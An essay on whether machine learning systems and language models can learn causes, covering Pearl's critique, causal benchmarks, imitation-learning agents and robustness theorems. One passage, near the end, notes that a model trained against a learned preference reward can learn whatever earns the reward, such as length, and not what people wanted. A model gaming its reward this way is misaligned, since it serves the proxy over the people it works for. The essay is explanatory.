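Such systems may not do as well in a laboratory, because mathematicians can check a guess so quickly. Suppose one guess in 10,000 is right. If a computer checks one guess a second, it will get through them all in under three hours. If each check takes a week of growing cells, a laboratory that runs ten at a time will need about 19 years. Engineers can also use a quick check during training, by rewarding a model whenever its answer passes. Anthropic's *agents in biology* contrasts software, where a program passes or fails its tests within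 moments, with biology, which has few rewards that are simple, verifiable and meaningful.

A laboratory result is also harder to interpret. Lean either accepts a proof or doesn't, but cells may die because the hypothesis was wrong, the culture was contaminated, or someone set the incubator to the wrong temperature. Laboratories have confirmed some hypotheses that AI systems proposed, and in each case someone first had to choose that hypothesis over the others as worth weeks of work.

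## Can a model learn about causes from text written by people?

A language model may have been trained on the reports of thousands of drug trials, though it has never run one. Pearl had not allowed for this in 2018, when he argued that systems fitted to data can't answer questions about actions. Dana Mackenzie, his co-author on *The Book of Why*, reports in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) that Pearl told him after trying ChatGPT that he "had to reconsider" his proof. Text can contain causal information, and a program can cite it without having seen the underlying data.

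A network trained on the clinic's records can't distinguish the three stories about the pill. But suppose the clinic runs a large randomised trial and someone writes an article about it. If the pill works, the article will give recovery rates of about 80% with the pill and 20% without it. In the other two stories, it will give about 50% for both. A network trained to predict the words of the article therefore has to learn different numbers depending on whether the pill works. This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns learners that have only observational data, because the article describes an intervention.

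### The firing squad

Pearl tested ChatGPT with a story from *The Book of Why*. A court orders an execution, a captain passes the order on as a signal, and two soldiers fire. They fire only on the signal, they never miss, and one bullet is enough to kill. The prisoner is dead. Would he be alive if the first soldier hadn't fired?

The prisoner would still have died if the first soldier had not fired, because the second soldier would have shot him. People find this easy to work out, but nobody could find the answer in a list of past cases. Suppose 100 prisoners have come before the court, which ordered the execution of 50. Both soldiers shot each of those 50, and neither shot any of the others.

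| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Seeing: of the prisoners the first soldier did not shoot, how many died? | 0% |
| Doing: if someone had jammed the first soldier's rifle every time, how many of the 100 would have died? | 50% |
| Imagining: of the prisoners who died, how many would have died even if the first soldier had held his fire? | 100% |

Only the 0% comes from counting. In the records the soldiers always fire together or not at all, so the other two answers depend on knowing how the order, the signal and the shots are connected. To get the 100%, one infers from a prisoner's death that the court gave the order, then works out what would have happened if the first soldier had held his fire and nothing else had been changed.

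ChatGPT's first answer to Pearl was that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, its answer was that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner, assuming he had received the signal and acted on it. Once it had the remaining details, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead because either shot was enough, and it correctly called this a case of overdetermination. Pearl graded this answer A+. He said that a network trained on data from real firing squads, and not on texts about causes, couldn't have understood the question.

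Pearl cautioned, however, that ChatGPT had no causal model, and so no structure for organizing new knowledge. He said it would need prompting from scratch to solve another problem with the same causal structure, such as one about inoculations. "It won't generalize," he said. For example, if a traveller has had two vaccines against the same disease and either gives full protection, anyone who has understood the firing squad problem can see that skipping one would have made no difference. Pearl didn't report testing ChatGPT on such a case, and his remark was about ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

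### Reciting and reasoning

Pearl and Mackenzie had proposed stories like this one as a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and must answer questions about its causes as well as a three-year-old could. The philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, explains why the old argument gave no reason to expect language models to fail it. Causal relations aren't visible in a table of data, but the word "cause" appears in text just as the word "red" does. If x is a text that describes a firing squad and y is a sentence about what would otherwise have happened, then P(y | x) is an ordinary association between pieces of text, which a network can learn from examples. A system limited to seeing, in the sense that it learns only associations between words, can therefore still give correct answers about doing and imagining.

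Tiehen thinks a machine could pass the test without grasping interventions or counterfactuals at all, by relying on text written by people who did grasp them. He considers this a fault in the test, and doesn't conclude that such a system understands causes.

Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues made a similar point more bluntly in 2023, when they called language models "causal parrots". Text contains causal facts, such as that altitude affects temperature, and these correlate with the questions people ask. A model that has learned the correlations can give the right answers without being able to reason about causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote a paper in which Willig and colleagues conclude from this that models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", and that nobody should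 expect their causal abilities to generalise.

A model that learned something from other people's writing isn't necessarily just reciting it. Very few doctors who say that smoking causes cancer have researched the question themselves. The test is whether the model can answer questions whose answers nobody has written down.

Pearl has given a reason why a model can't answer many causal questions by recitation alone. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview, he recalled arguing that a machine that fakes intelligence must have it, because faking is so hard. The number of possible causal questions grows extremely fast with the number of variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, someone could set each one to yes, set it to no or leave it alone, which makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, not counting counterfactuals. A list of memorised answers would have to be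 enormous, whereas a causal model needs only one equation for each variable. Pearl thinks language models get around this because they "steal from the Internet". But people have written down the answers to only a tiny fraction of such questions, so a model that reliably answers the rest must be doing more than copying.

### Tests with and without familiar names

Two studies from 2023 seemed to conflict. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. It was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier algorithms, which used measurements. GPT-4 had only the variables' names and whatever it had learned about them from text. The researchers also found that it had memorised part of the test.

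This kind of knowledge is useful even if second-hand, because it can help researchers draw a causal diagram. But the test couldn't show whether GPT-4 could work out a causal link it hadn't read about.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested that by removing the variables' names. Each problem in their Corr2Cause test lists the correlations in a small system of variables, labeled A, B and C, and the task is to determine whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved, then both must affect C, as rain and the sprinkler both wet the lawn. In many other cases, several causal diagrams fit the correlations, and the claim doesn't follow.

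GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random guessing, on a measure that is high only if a model accepts most of the valid claims and few of the invalid ones. Further training on problems of this kind greatly raised the scores of some smaller models, but *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) points out that merely relabelling the variables made these models fail again. They had apparently learned patterns in the wording of the problems.

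Another result from that period fits the description of models as parrots. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus scored steadily lower on sets of causal questions based on more recent texts. Models are less likely to have seen recent texts in training. But the newer questions may also have been harder for other reasons, and the models rarely accepted a false causal claim.

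None of these scores applies to current models. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* found that models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, did much better on Corr2Cause than conventional ones. This makes sense because the problems can be solved mechanically, though not by a model that has to answer immediately. Three variables allow only 25 causal diagrams without loops, so one can go through them, cross out those that conflict with the stated correlations, and check whether the claim holds in all that remain.

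*CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on causal questions that require data analysis. On one set of problems, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 96.1%, compared with 81.0% for the older GPT-5.5. On a larger set, the rates were 90.4% and 69.0%, and three other models ranked above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was also smaller than GPT-5.5's on both sets, by more than half on the first.

Some weaknesses persisted in models from late 2025. *ClimateCause* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 on sentences from climate reports. The model was good at telling how two events vary together, but unreliable at identifying causal chains, where one event leads to a second and the second to a third. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this, but the model still made some of the mistakes when it received the causal diagram along with the sentence.

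"Causal parrot" reasonably described much of what language models did in 2023, but it fits current ones poorly. A model that solves problems about variables labelled only A, B and C can't be repeating what it read about them. It may have learned the method from textbooks, as students do. These tests are also limited because they supply either the correlations or the data, so the model never has to decide what to change in order to find something out.

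### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied whether a system could learn to do science just by reading about earlier experiments, and then carry out new ones successfully.

They built simulated systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. Each episode began with five steps in which an agent could set variables and see how the others responded. The agent then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose what to set.

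During training, the agent only received recordings of an expert program that set each variable in turn, used the results to work out the links, and then took the best action. Gradient descent adjusted the agent's network to predict the expert's next action, much as it adjusts a language model to predict the next word.

In all the training systems, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although a common cause could still make them correlated. An agent that picked up only the regularities in the recordings would have learned never to use D to change E. In the test systems, D was on the path of the strongest influence on E, and in some of them setting D was the best way to raise E. The network had a separate input and output for each variable, so nothing in its design implied that what held for A and B would also hold for D and E.

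The agent experimented on the new systems, discovered that D affected E, and used D when the goal called for it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether simpler rules could explain its choices, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest E, picking the variable that had changed E the most, or relying on correlations. The agent's choices matched the best strategy significantly more closely than they matched any of these rules.

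The expert always experimented in the same way, starting at a random variable and working through the rest in order, so the agent could copy the routine on any new system. The routine showed the agent what happens when somebody sets each variable, which is the information that observational data lack. The agent then only had to use that information as the expert would have. It had learned this method from the recordings, but it learned how each new system worked from its own experiments. In a further test, Lampinen and colleagues found that watching the new system without intervening was not enough.

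When there are thousands of variables, testing them all isn't practical, so scientists use what they know to decide which ones to test. An extended version had ten variables, but only five mattered in any episode, and a cue showed which five. The expert experimented only on those. The researchers left some combinations of five variables out of the training data. When the agent met one of these combinations, it usually set each of the five relevant variables once and left the others alone. It had learned to adapt its experiments to the cue, but it didn't have to do what Wentworth regards as the hard part, working out which variables might matter.

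### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game with coloured, textured shapes. In each round, one feature, such as shape, determines the reward, but the agent isn't told which. The agent earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in that feature. In three practice trials, it can use a magic wand to change an object's features. For example, it might make one object the only square, then pick it up to see whether it earns a reward. In the last trial, the wand is gone and each object is unique in a different feature. In this game, imitation worked much better when the agent also learned to predict short explanations, such as that the object was correct because shape determined the reward and it was the only square.

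The most surprising result came from training data in which the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, while others learned to predict explanations that mentioned a different feature. When the researchers then separated the features, each agent chose the object that was unique in the feature its explanations had mentioned.

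Like the causal diagram for the kidney stone data, the explanations added something the data didn't contain. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide the reference to "the world outside the data" that Pearl had found missing in 2018. This seems right, but it also means that the agents relied on the explanations being correct. The agents drew different conclusions from the same data depending on which feature the explanations named, so a mistaken explanation would presumably have misled them just as effectively.

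Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which one of two features, such as colour or shape, counted. It then had to choose experiments and use their results in a round where the third feature counted. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. This was a modest test, because the model chose from a list of options and the researchers had selected examples that worked well for the two familiar features.

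Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that there were few possible experiments to choose from. The results also depended on the agent being able to intervene after training. They expect agents that act during training to learn better strategies than agents that only imitate, and they regard confounding as a problem for any learner.

The study doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the expert in the recordings had set the variables on purpose, so the data were not observational. Lampinen and colleagues remark that the results in a scientific paper don't become observational when someone else reads them. The study does refute a common inference from how a system was trained to what it can do afterwards, since the agent was trained passively, by imitation, but could still investigate a link it had never seen. It also weakens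 the reason for thinking that a system like ChatGPT could never apply a solution to a new case, though it doesn't show that the ChatGPT of 2023 could.

### What is left of the argument

In 2023 Pearl said that the restrictions of the ladder no longer held for systems trained on text. In the Peterman Post interview he says instead that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because the text they are trained on already comes from a higher level. For example, they are trained on articles by doctors who have observed patients who smoke and patients who don't, and have interpreted what they saw. The two statements differ mostly in wording, and the newer wording is more accurate. 网易's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026), which covered the interview that August, calls him one of the most influential critics of relying on language models.

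Pearl describes a language model as an average of the judgments people have put on the internet, which the model can't control. He says this average is often wise but can also be dangerous. A language model trained on the medical writing of the 1990s would probably have repeated the claim that hormones protect women against heart disease. More articles based on the same kind of study wouldn't have corrected the claim, but a report of the randomised trial could have. Tiehen's P(y | x) is the probability that people will write something, which is a good guide to the truth only where the writers had good evidence.

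Pearl therefore proposes a different test, in which the system gets raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, runs some experiments, and is judged on whether it can act as an automated scientist. He thinks language models can't do this "without access to the Internet articles". He contrasts them with a baby, who plays with toys in a crib until it understands that the green ones make a noise and the yellow ones don't. He sees no obstacle to human-level AI in a system that combines a language model's ability to find patterns with an explicit calculus of interventions and counterfactuals. The philosophers 吴 and 俞 (2025) think language models have overcome Pearl's criticism of machine learning, but they agree that equipping machines with causal inference engines is still worthwhile.

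Testing the system on raw data is a good idea, but excluding everything it has read seems too strict. Human epidemiologists have read textbooks, and Pearl himself believes that people are born with a template for causal models. A network with no training on text would have neither. It would be fairer to let the system keep its general knowledge and give it a problem whose solution nobody has published. The altered mechanisms in MechBench come close to this. GPT-6 Astra identified nearly half of them, so a model can do more than summarise articles.

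Pearl's argument still holds for individual questions, though not for whole classes of machine. Suppose a company develops a new drug and some doctors start to prescribe it, but nobody has run a trial. A language model can use everything ever written about similar drugs to make an informed guess, which may be very good. It can also analyse the prescription records, and may identify more possible confounders than most doctors would. But if two accounts of the drug's effect fit both the records and everything anyone has written, the model can't determine which is true by reading more of the same. Pearl says that with raw data a language model "will be in the same difficulty as you are", and a doctor in that position would ask for a trial.

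## What changes when the learner can act?

A program that chooses its own actions can run a trial itself instead of relying on others to run one. Reinforcement learning makes the program more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Engineers often use gradient descent for this, so training still consists of adjusting parameters. But the data set isn't fixed, because the program's choices determine what data it gets. These data are interventional because each choice sets a variable from outside.

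### Learning which headline works

Researchers call the simplest version a bandit problem, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. Suppose a news site can show each visitor one of two headlines. Headline A would get clicks from 40% of visitors and headline B from 60%, but the site doesn't know these rates.

The site could run an A/B test, the web industry's name for a randomised experiment with two versions. If it shows each headline to 500 visitors chosen at random, it can expect 200 clicks on A and 300 on B. The result is easy to interpret, but showing B to all 1,000 visitors would have brought about 600 clicks, so the test loses about 100.

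A bandit program is designed to lose fewer clicks by using its results as they come in. One obvious rule is to try each headline once and then always show the one with the higher click rate so far. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the visitor who sees A clicks and the one who sees B doesn't. B's rate is then zero and A's can never fall to zero, so the program shows A forever. More visitors wouldn't correct the mistake, because none of them would see B.

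The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best to learn about it. Suppose the program picks a headline at random for one visitor in ten. It will eventually find that B is better, and from then on it will show B to about 95% of visitors and get about 590 clicks per thousand. But only about 50 visitors in each thousand will see A, so an estimate of A's click rate from them is typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 2 in the A/B test.

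The program chooses headlines using only past results and random numbers, so a visitor's own habits can't affect which one they see. But if the program shows B more often as the day goes on, and evening visitors click more on everything, the totals will exaggerate B's advantage. Anyone who analyses the data later needs to know what the program based its choices on. Gordon and colleagues lacked most of that information for Facebook's advertisements.

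### Pearl's "level one and three-fourths"

In 2023 Mackenzie asked Pearl whether reinforcement learning lets a machine reach the second level of the ladder. Pearl agreed that it trains machines on interventions, but placed these machines at "level one and three-fourths". After many games of chess, he said, a machine can decide that move A leads to checkmate more often than move B. But without a causal model, it can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or work out what would happen if it did both A and B.

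Pearl is right about the headline program, which stores only a click rate for each headline and so can't predict how a third would do. Similarly, a learner that has tried fertiliser and irrigation only separately can't infer that using both doubles the harvest. Even a correct causal diagram wouldn't be enough, because it would show that both affect the harvest but not how their effects combine.

Chess programs do more than store a success rate for each move. A network that evaluates positions can also evaluate new ones, so it can judge an untried move, though it may be wrong. DeepMind's program MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi, had no built-in rules for simulating future moves. It learned from its own games to predict what its moves would lead to, and planned with those predictions. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls such methods model-based, because they learn how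 an environment responds to actions and reason with that knowledge. Model-free methods adjust the system's strategy directly from its results.

Model-based methods learn a world model. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people also use that term for video generators and learned simulators. A network trained on ordinary videos, with no record of actions, may produce very realistic pictures, but it has learned only from observational data. To plan, a system must be able to predict what follows from each action.

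A system with such a model can predict the result of actions it has never combined, if they come one after the other. Let s be the present state and a and b two actions. The probability of ending in state s″ is

P(s″ | s, a then b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) P(s″ | s′, b)

where the sum runs over the states s′ that could come in between. If each step forward succeeds 90% of the time for a robot, it can calculate that two in a row will succeed 81% of the time without trying them. This works only if the state includes everything from the past that still matters. So Pearl's claim is too strong for actions in sequence. It holds for actions taken at the same moment, unless the learner assumes something about how their effects combine.

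### Rewarding an agent for finding causes

Model-free training can also produce an agent that experiments, as Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. Each episode used a new system of five variables, one of them hidden from the agent. Each variable was the sum of its causes, some with a minus sign, plus a little noise. The agent had four steps in which it could set a visible variable to 5 and look at the others. In the quiz that followed, the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable it expected to be highest, receiving that variable's value as its reward.

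Suppose A raises B and lowers C by the same amount. An agent that sets A to 5 will see B near 5 and C near −5. If the quiz sets A to −5, the agent should pick C, which will be near 5. If the quiz sets B to −5 instead, C will be near zero. In observational data, a low B suggests a low A and therefore a high C, but setting B from outside does not change A or C.

The researchers trained the network on many such systems, then froze its parameters and tested it on 408 causal structures that had not appeared in training, even under different variable names. When a hidden common cause was involved, which is where one would expect intervention to matter, agents that could intervene earned significantly more than agents with only observational data. Agents that chose their own interventions also did better than agents that intervened at random, though this may not have taken much skill. With four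 visible variables and four steps, it is enough to set each variable once, which random choice does only 9% of the time.

The reward depended on causes, but nobody had built any principle of causal inference into the agents. Lampinen and colleagues later got similar behaviour from imitation. The agents in the 2019 study had never set a variable to −5, so they had to predict the result of an intervention they hadn't tried. They could do this because every system in training followed the same kind of equation, in which reversing a cause reverses its effects. Training had in effect taught them to assume this, and their predictions would presumably have been wrong in a world where it was false.

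### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems about what an agent must know if it does well in many circumstances. Both measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible one.

The first theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), assumes that an agent's regret stays small after any of a very wide range of interventions on its environment, and that the agent is told which intervention has happened. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the agent's decisions don't change the environment, as with a bet on the weather. Someone who knows the agent's goal can then use its choices to work out the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects its reward, except in a set of cases with measure zero. The result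 is exact if the agent is optimal and approximate if its regret is small.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose a forecaster earns a reward for correctly predicting whether a patient at the clinic will recover. We tell it that with probability q the clinic has made the patient take the pill, and that otherwise something has ruled out recovery. If p is the probability of recovery under do(X=1), this patient recovers with probability qp, so the forecaster should predict recovery only when q is above 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, it is treating p as 0.8, which is correct if the pill works. If it doesn't switch until q reaches 1, it is treating p as 0.5, as in the other two stories.

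The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could learn p, though people may take it to mean that a well-trained agent will acquire a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so the clinic's records alone wouldn't be enough. The theorem is therefore consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. Robust agents need causal knowledge, and they have to get it from interventions or assumptions.

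The assumption that decisions don't change the environment excludes most of reinforcement learning, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the result without it. The assumption that the agent copes with every change to every relevant variable is harder to accept, since no real agent does. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

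The second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that the environment has finitely many states and unchanging rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It achieves every goal with up to n stages at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

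√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The researchers recover P by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed 70% of the time. It can achieve its goal by pressing a left button and then succeeding at most k times in ten attempts, or by pressing a right button and then succeeding more than k times. If k is 6, the right button is better, with a 65% chance of achieving the goal against 35% for the left. If k is 7, the left button is better, with 62% against 38%. The robot switches to the left button when k reaches 7, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 10, or 0.7. For δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 15 percentage points with ten attempts and 1.5 with a thousand.

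In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But giving an agent goals of this kind is almost the same as asking it for the probability. An agent that pursues only one goal might reveal much less. With 20 states and 5 actions, choosing one action for each state means picking one of 5²⁰ policies, which gives about 46 bits, far too few to specify the 1,900 probabilities that describe the environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the very next step. It only has to identify the best action, just as the headline program can identify B as better without estimating by how much.

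*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or sometimes act at random. Cifuentes says that assuming these cases away weakens the result. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also requires the agent to do well only on average. It proves that agents that see only part of their environment need a memory that distinguishes situations with different prospects. When the agent sees everything and choosing an action counts as an intervention, its choices reveal what interventions do, but in general not what would have happened otherwise.

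Even an agent that can achieve every goal may not know how the things it changes affect each other. Suppose pressing a switch starts a motor and lights a lamp. An agent can turn both on without knowing whether the motor powers the lamp, but it would need to know this if someone disconnected the motor. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. They caution that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

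Pearl said that a learner needs a causal model to handle actions it hasn't tried. The theorems largely support him on that point, but they don't support his view that systems trained by reward lack such a model. A system that copes with enough new situations has one, at least in the sense that its choices encode it.

### Copying the driver

A learner trained to copy actions without taking any itself can mistake an effect for a cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road.

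Suppose the recording has ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds. If the light comes on one picture after the driver starts to brake, the rule "brake when the light is on" is right for 29 of the 30 pictures. The rule would do equally well on held-out recordings. On the road, the light is off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light is on, so it never brakes. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn about pedestrians, and drives better.

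De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. In the video game Pong, networks given the expert's previous action predicted the next one better on held-out recordings but scored worse when they played. Their paper also cites a study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. A network given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but it drove only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

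To solve the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any chosen set of its inputs. They then let it act using different sets of inputs and kept the inputs that brought the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this method identified the true causes after a few dozen attempts. Another option was to ask the expert what to do in situations the network had got into. Both solutions use interventions to get information the recordings lack.

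More recordings don't necessarily help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case in which the shortcut is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data would remove it. It also lists recent robots that ignore their instructions and respond to the position of the camera, and calls such failures a standing hazard of imitation learning. Some researchers attribute such failures to the difference between the situations in the recordings and those the learner's own actions lead to. That explanation seems compatible with the shortcut explanation, since the network's reliance on the light makes the difference harmful here.

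### Language models also act

Language models are no longer just passive learners. Developers still begin by training them to predict text, but then train them with rewards, often on tasks with many steps. In a programming task, for example, a model may read files, change the code, run the tests and see the results, and it receives a reward if the final program works.

Repairing a program involves many small experiments. If a web page loads slowly, the model can switch off a database query and measure the time again. If the page is just as slow, the query probably isn't the cause. Software suits Mill's method of difference well, because two copies of a program can be identical in every respect but one. These experiments produce interventional data, so the model can learn things about software that people haven't written down.

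But these interventions change software, not the physical world. Programming alone can't show whether a new drug works. Laboratory results are also usually slower and more ambiguous than a program's. General habits, such as changing one thing at a time, could carry over to a laboratory, but we would have to test models' experiments to find out.

Acting also can't correct a mistaken reward. Developers of language models often train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which networks that learned rewards from people's preferences confused causes with correlates, even with large numbers of comparisons. If people usually prefer answers that are both careful and long, such a network may reward length. Trial and error can then teach the language model what earns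 the reward, but it can't show the model what people wanted.

Some of the environments are now fitted networks too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, so that it can replace them. An agent that practises in this simulator intervenes on the simulator rather than on the real software. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a command will delete a file, the agent will learn to avoid that command, and only running it on a real computer would reveal the mistake.

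## Do language models run controlled experiments when they can?

Repairing software gives language models plenty of practice in changing one thing and observing the result. To find out whether they experiment as well on unfamiliar systems, researchers have built small artificial worlds with hidden rules and let models choose what to change. A model can't have read about these worlds, and the researchers can inspect every step it took and its final answer.

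### Direct and total effects

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests, with 13 models from five companies and 6,727 attempts. A model sees an outcome, Y, and a list of variables named with random strings. It has to report which variables affect Y directly, and how strongly. It can spend a limited budget on observational records or on experiments, which use more of the budget per case. In an experiment, the model sets one or more variables to chosen values in half of the cases and to different values in the other half. The program randomly assigns cases to the two halves.

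The word "directly" makes the task harder. Suppose each unit of A adds 2 to B, each unit of B adds 3 to Y, and A has no other influence on Y. If the model raises A by one unit and lets B change in response, Y rises by 6. This is A's total effect, all of which passes through B. To measure the direct effect, the model has to set B to the same value in both halves of the experiment. Y then stays the same when A rises, which shows that A doesn't belong on the list. If each unit of A also lowered Y by 6 directly, the two influences would cancel, and raising A without fixing B would leave Y unchanged.

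Liu and colleagues count an experiment as controlled only if it holds the other variables fixed in this way. By that standard, a properly randomised experiment on A alone is uncontrolled, even though it correctly shows how changing A would affect Y. A low count of controlled experiments may therefore mean only that a model ran experiments suited to a different question.

### A bigger budget

Liu and colleagues did most of their detailed tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the weaker models in the study. Apparently using this model, they raised the budget 125-fold in the linear setting, where every effect is a fixed amount per unit. The share of attempts that found exactly the right variables rose from 17% to 78%. But the model ran no controlled experiments below the top budget, and only 15% of attempts at the top budget contained one.

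The larger budget did change the kind of mistake the model made. At the lowest budget, 90% of the errors concerned variables it had never tested. At the highest, none did, and 81% came from experiments that hadn't held the other variables fixed, though only 16 errors remained. The model could do so well without controlled experiments because many of the systems had no indirect paths, so a variable's total effect equaled its direct effect. In a comparison of systems with different structures, uncontrolled experiments accounted for 1% of errors in those without indirect paths and 44% in those with them.

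In another test, Liu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct causal diagram, so it only had to measure the effects. It ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts. They also gave it ready-made experimental data. It found exactly the right variables in 14 of 15 systems when the data came from controlled experiments, but in only 9 of 15 when the other variables had been free to respond. So it could usually interpret good data, but it often failed to notice when the data didn't suit the question.

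### Was the problem design or analysis?

Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the model's first mistake. In the linear setting, they attribute 94.4% of these errors to experimental design and very few to wrong conclusions from good evidence. In a slightly smaller sample, about 62% of the errors involved variables that no experiment had tested. Another 21% came from experiments that didn't isolate the direct effect, and 11% from experiments with too few cases.

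The 94.4% figure depends heavily on how one counts, because it ignores the observational records the models had bought. Every variable in these systems is visible, so there are no hidden confounders, and a suitable regression on the records can recover the direct effects. Liu and colleagues ran such regressions on each model's records. When they credited the models with evidence these regressions could have used, the share of errors due to design fell from 94% to 31%. For most of the other errors, the model had enough data to find the answer but hadn't done the analysis.

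A simple program that only analysed observational records found exactly the right variables in 296 of 300 trials, using a fifth of the usual budget. A program that ran a controlled experiment on each variable needed the full budget to do equally well. Agents running six different language models found the right variables in 16 of 48 attempts, mostly with even larger budgets. A form of curve fitting therefore passed this test of experimentation on the smallest budget, and the language models often failed to do the curve fitting too. If there had been a hidden common cause, the regressions could have gone wrong, while an experiment that set the variable directly would still have worked.

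The figure is also weak evidence about the best models, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the errors and GPT-5.6 Terra, which made the next most, made 134.

### Which models experiment without being told?

The models differ most clearly in the nonlinear setting, where a variable's effect can change with the dose and the model has to estimate the whole curve. The table shows the median number of controlled experiments the models ran per attempt without being told how to proceed. The error is the typical gap between the estimated and true curves, relative to the size of the doses.

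| Model | Controlled experiments | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 0.05 |

Most of these models run controlled experiments unprompted, but their rankings vary between tests. On a harder set of linear systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash found exactly the right variables 91% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 36% of the time.

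The table can't show that controlled experiments reduce the error, because a better model may both run more of them and analyse its data better. Liu and colleagues tested this by instructing some models to take an observational sample, test each variable while holding the others fixed, try at least four doses of each variable that seems to matter, use the remaining budget where it reduces uncertainty most, and stop once the answer is clear. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from no controlled experiments to nine, and its error fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Qwen3.7 Plus went from one to seven, and its error fell from 0.60 to 0.16. Both were still less accurate than any of the stronger models were without the instruction.

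In the linear setting, a written procedure had a similar effect on three models that had run no controlled experiments. With it, they ran 2.7 to 4.5 such experiments per attempt and found exactly the right variables 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 100% of the time without the procedure. Liu and colleagues conclude that "the behavior is installable; the capability is not". That seems too strong, because the other two models that ran controlled experiments unprompted scored only 60% and 53%, below two of the three models given the procedure. But the samples were small, probably 15 systems per model.

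Limiting how many cases a model could request at once also raised the share of attempts with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and the share with exactly the right variables from 21% to 64%. The limit was close to the number of cases one good test needed, so the model no longer had to work out that number.

### Any of them or all of them?

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same puzzle. A machine switches on when certain objects, called "nexioms", are on it. The player can test any combination of four objects, and has to work out which are nexioms and whether the machine needs all of them or just one.

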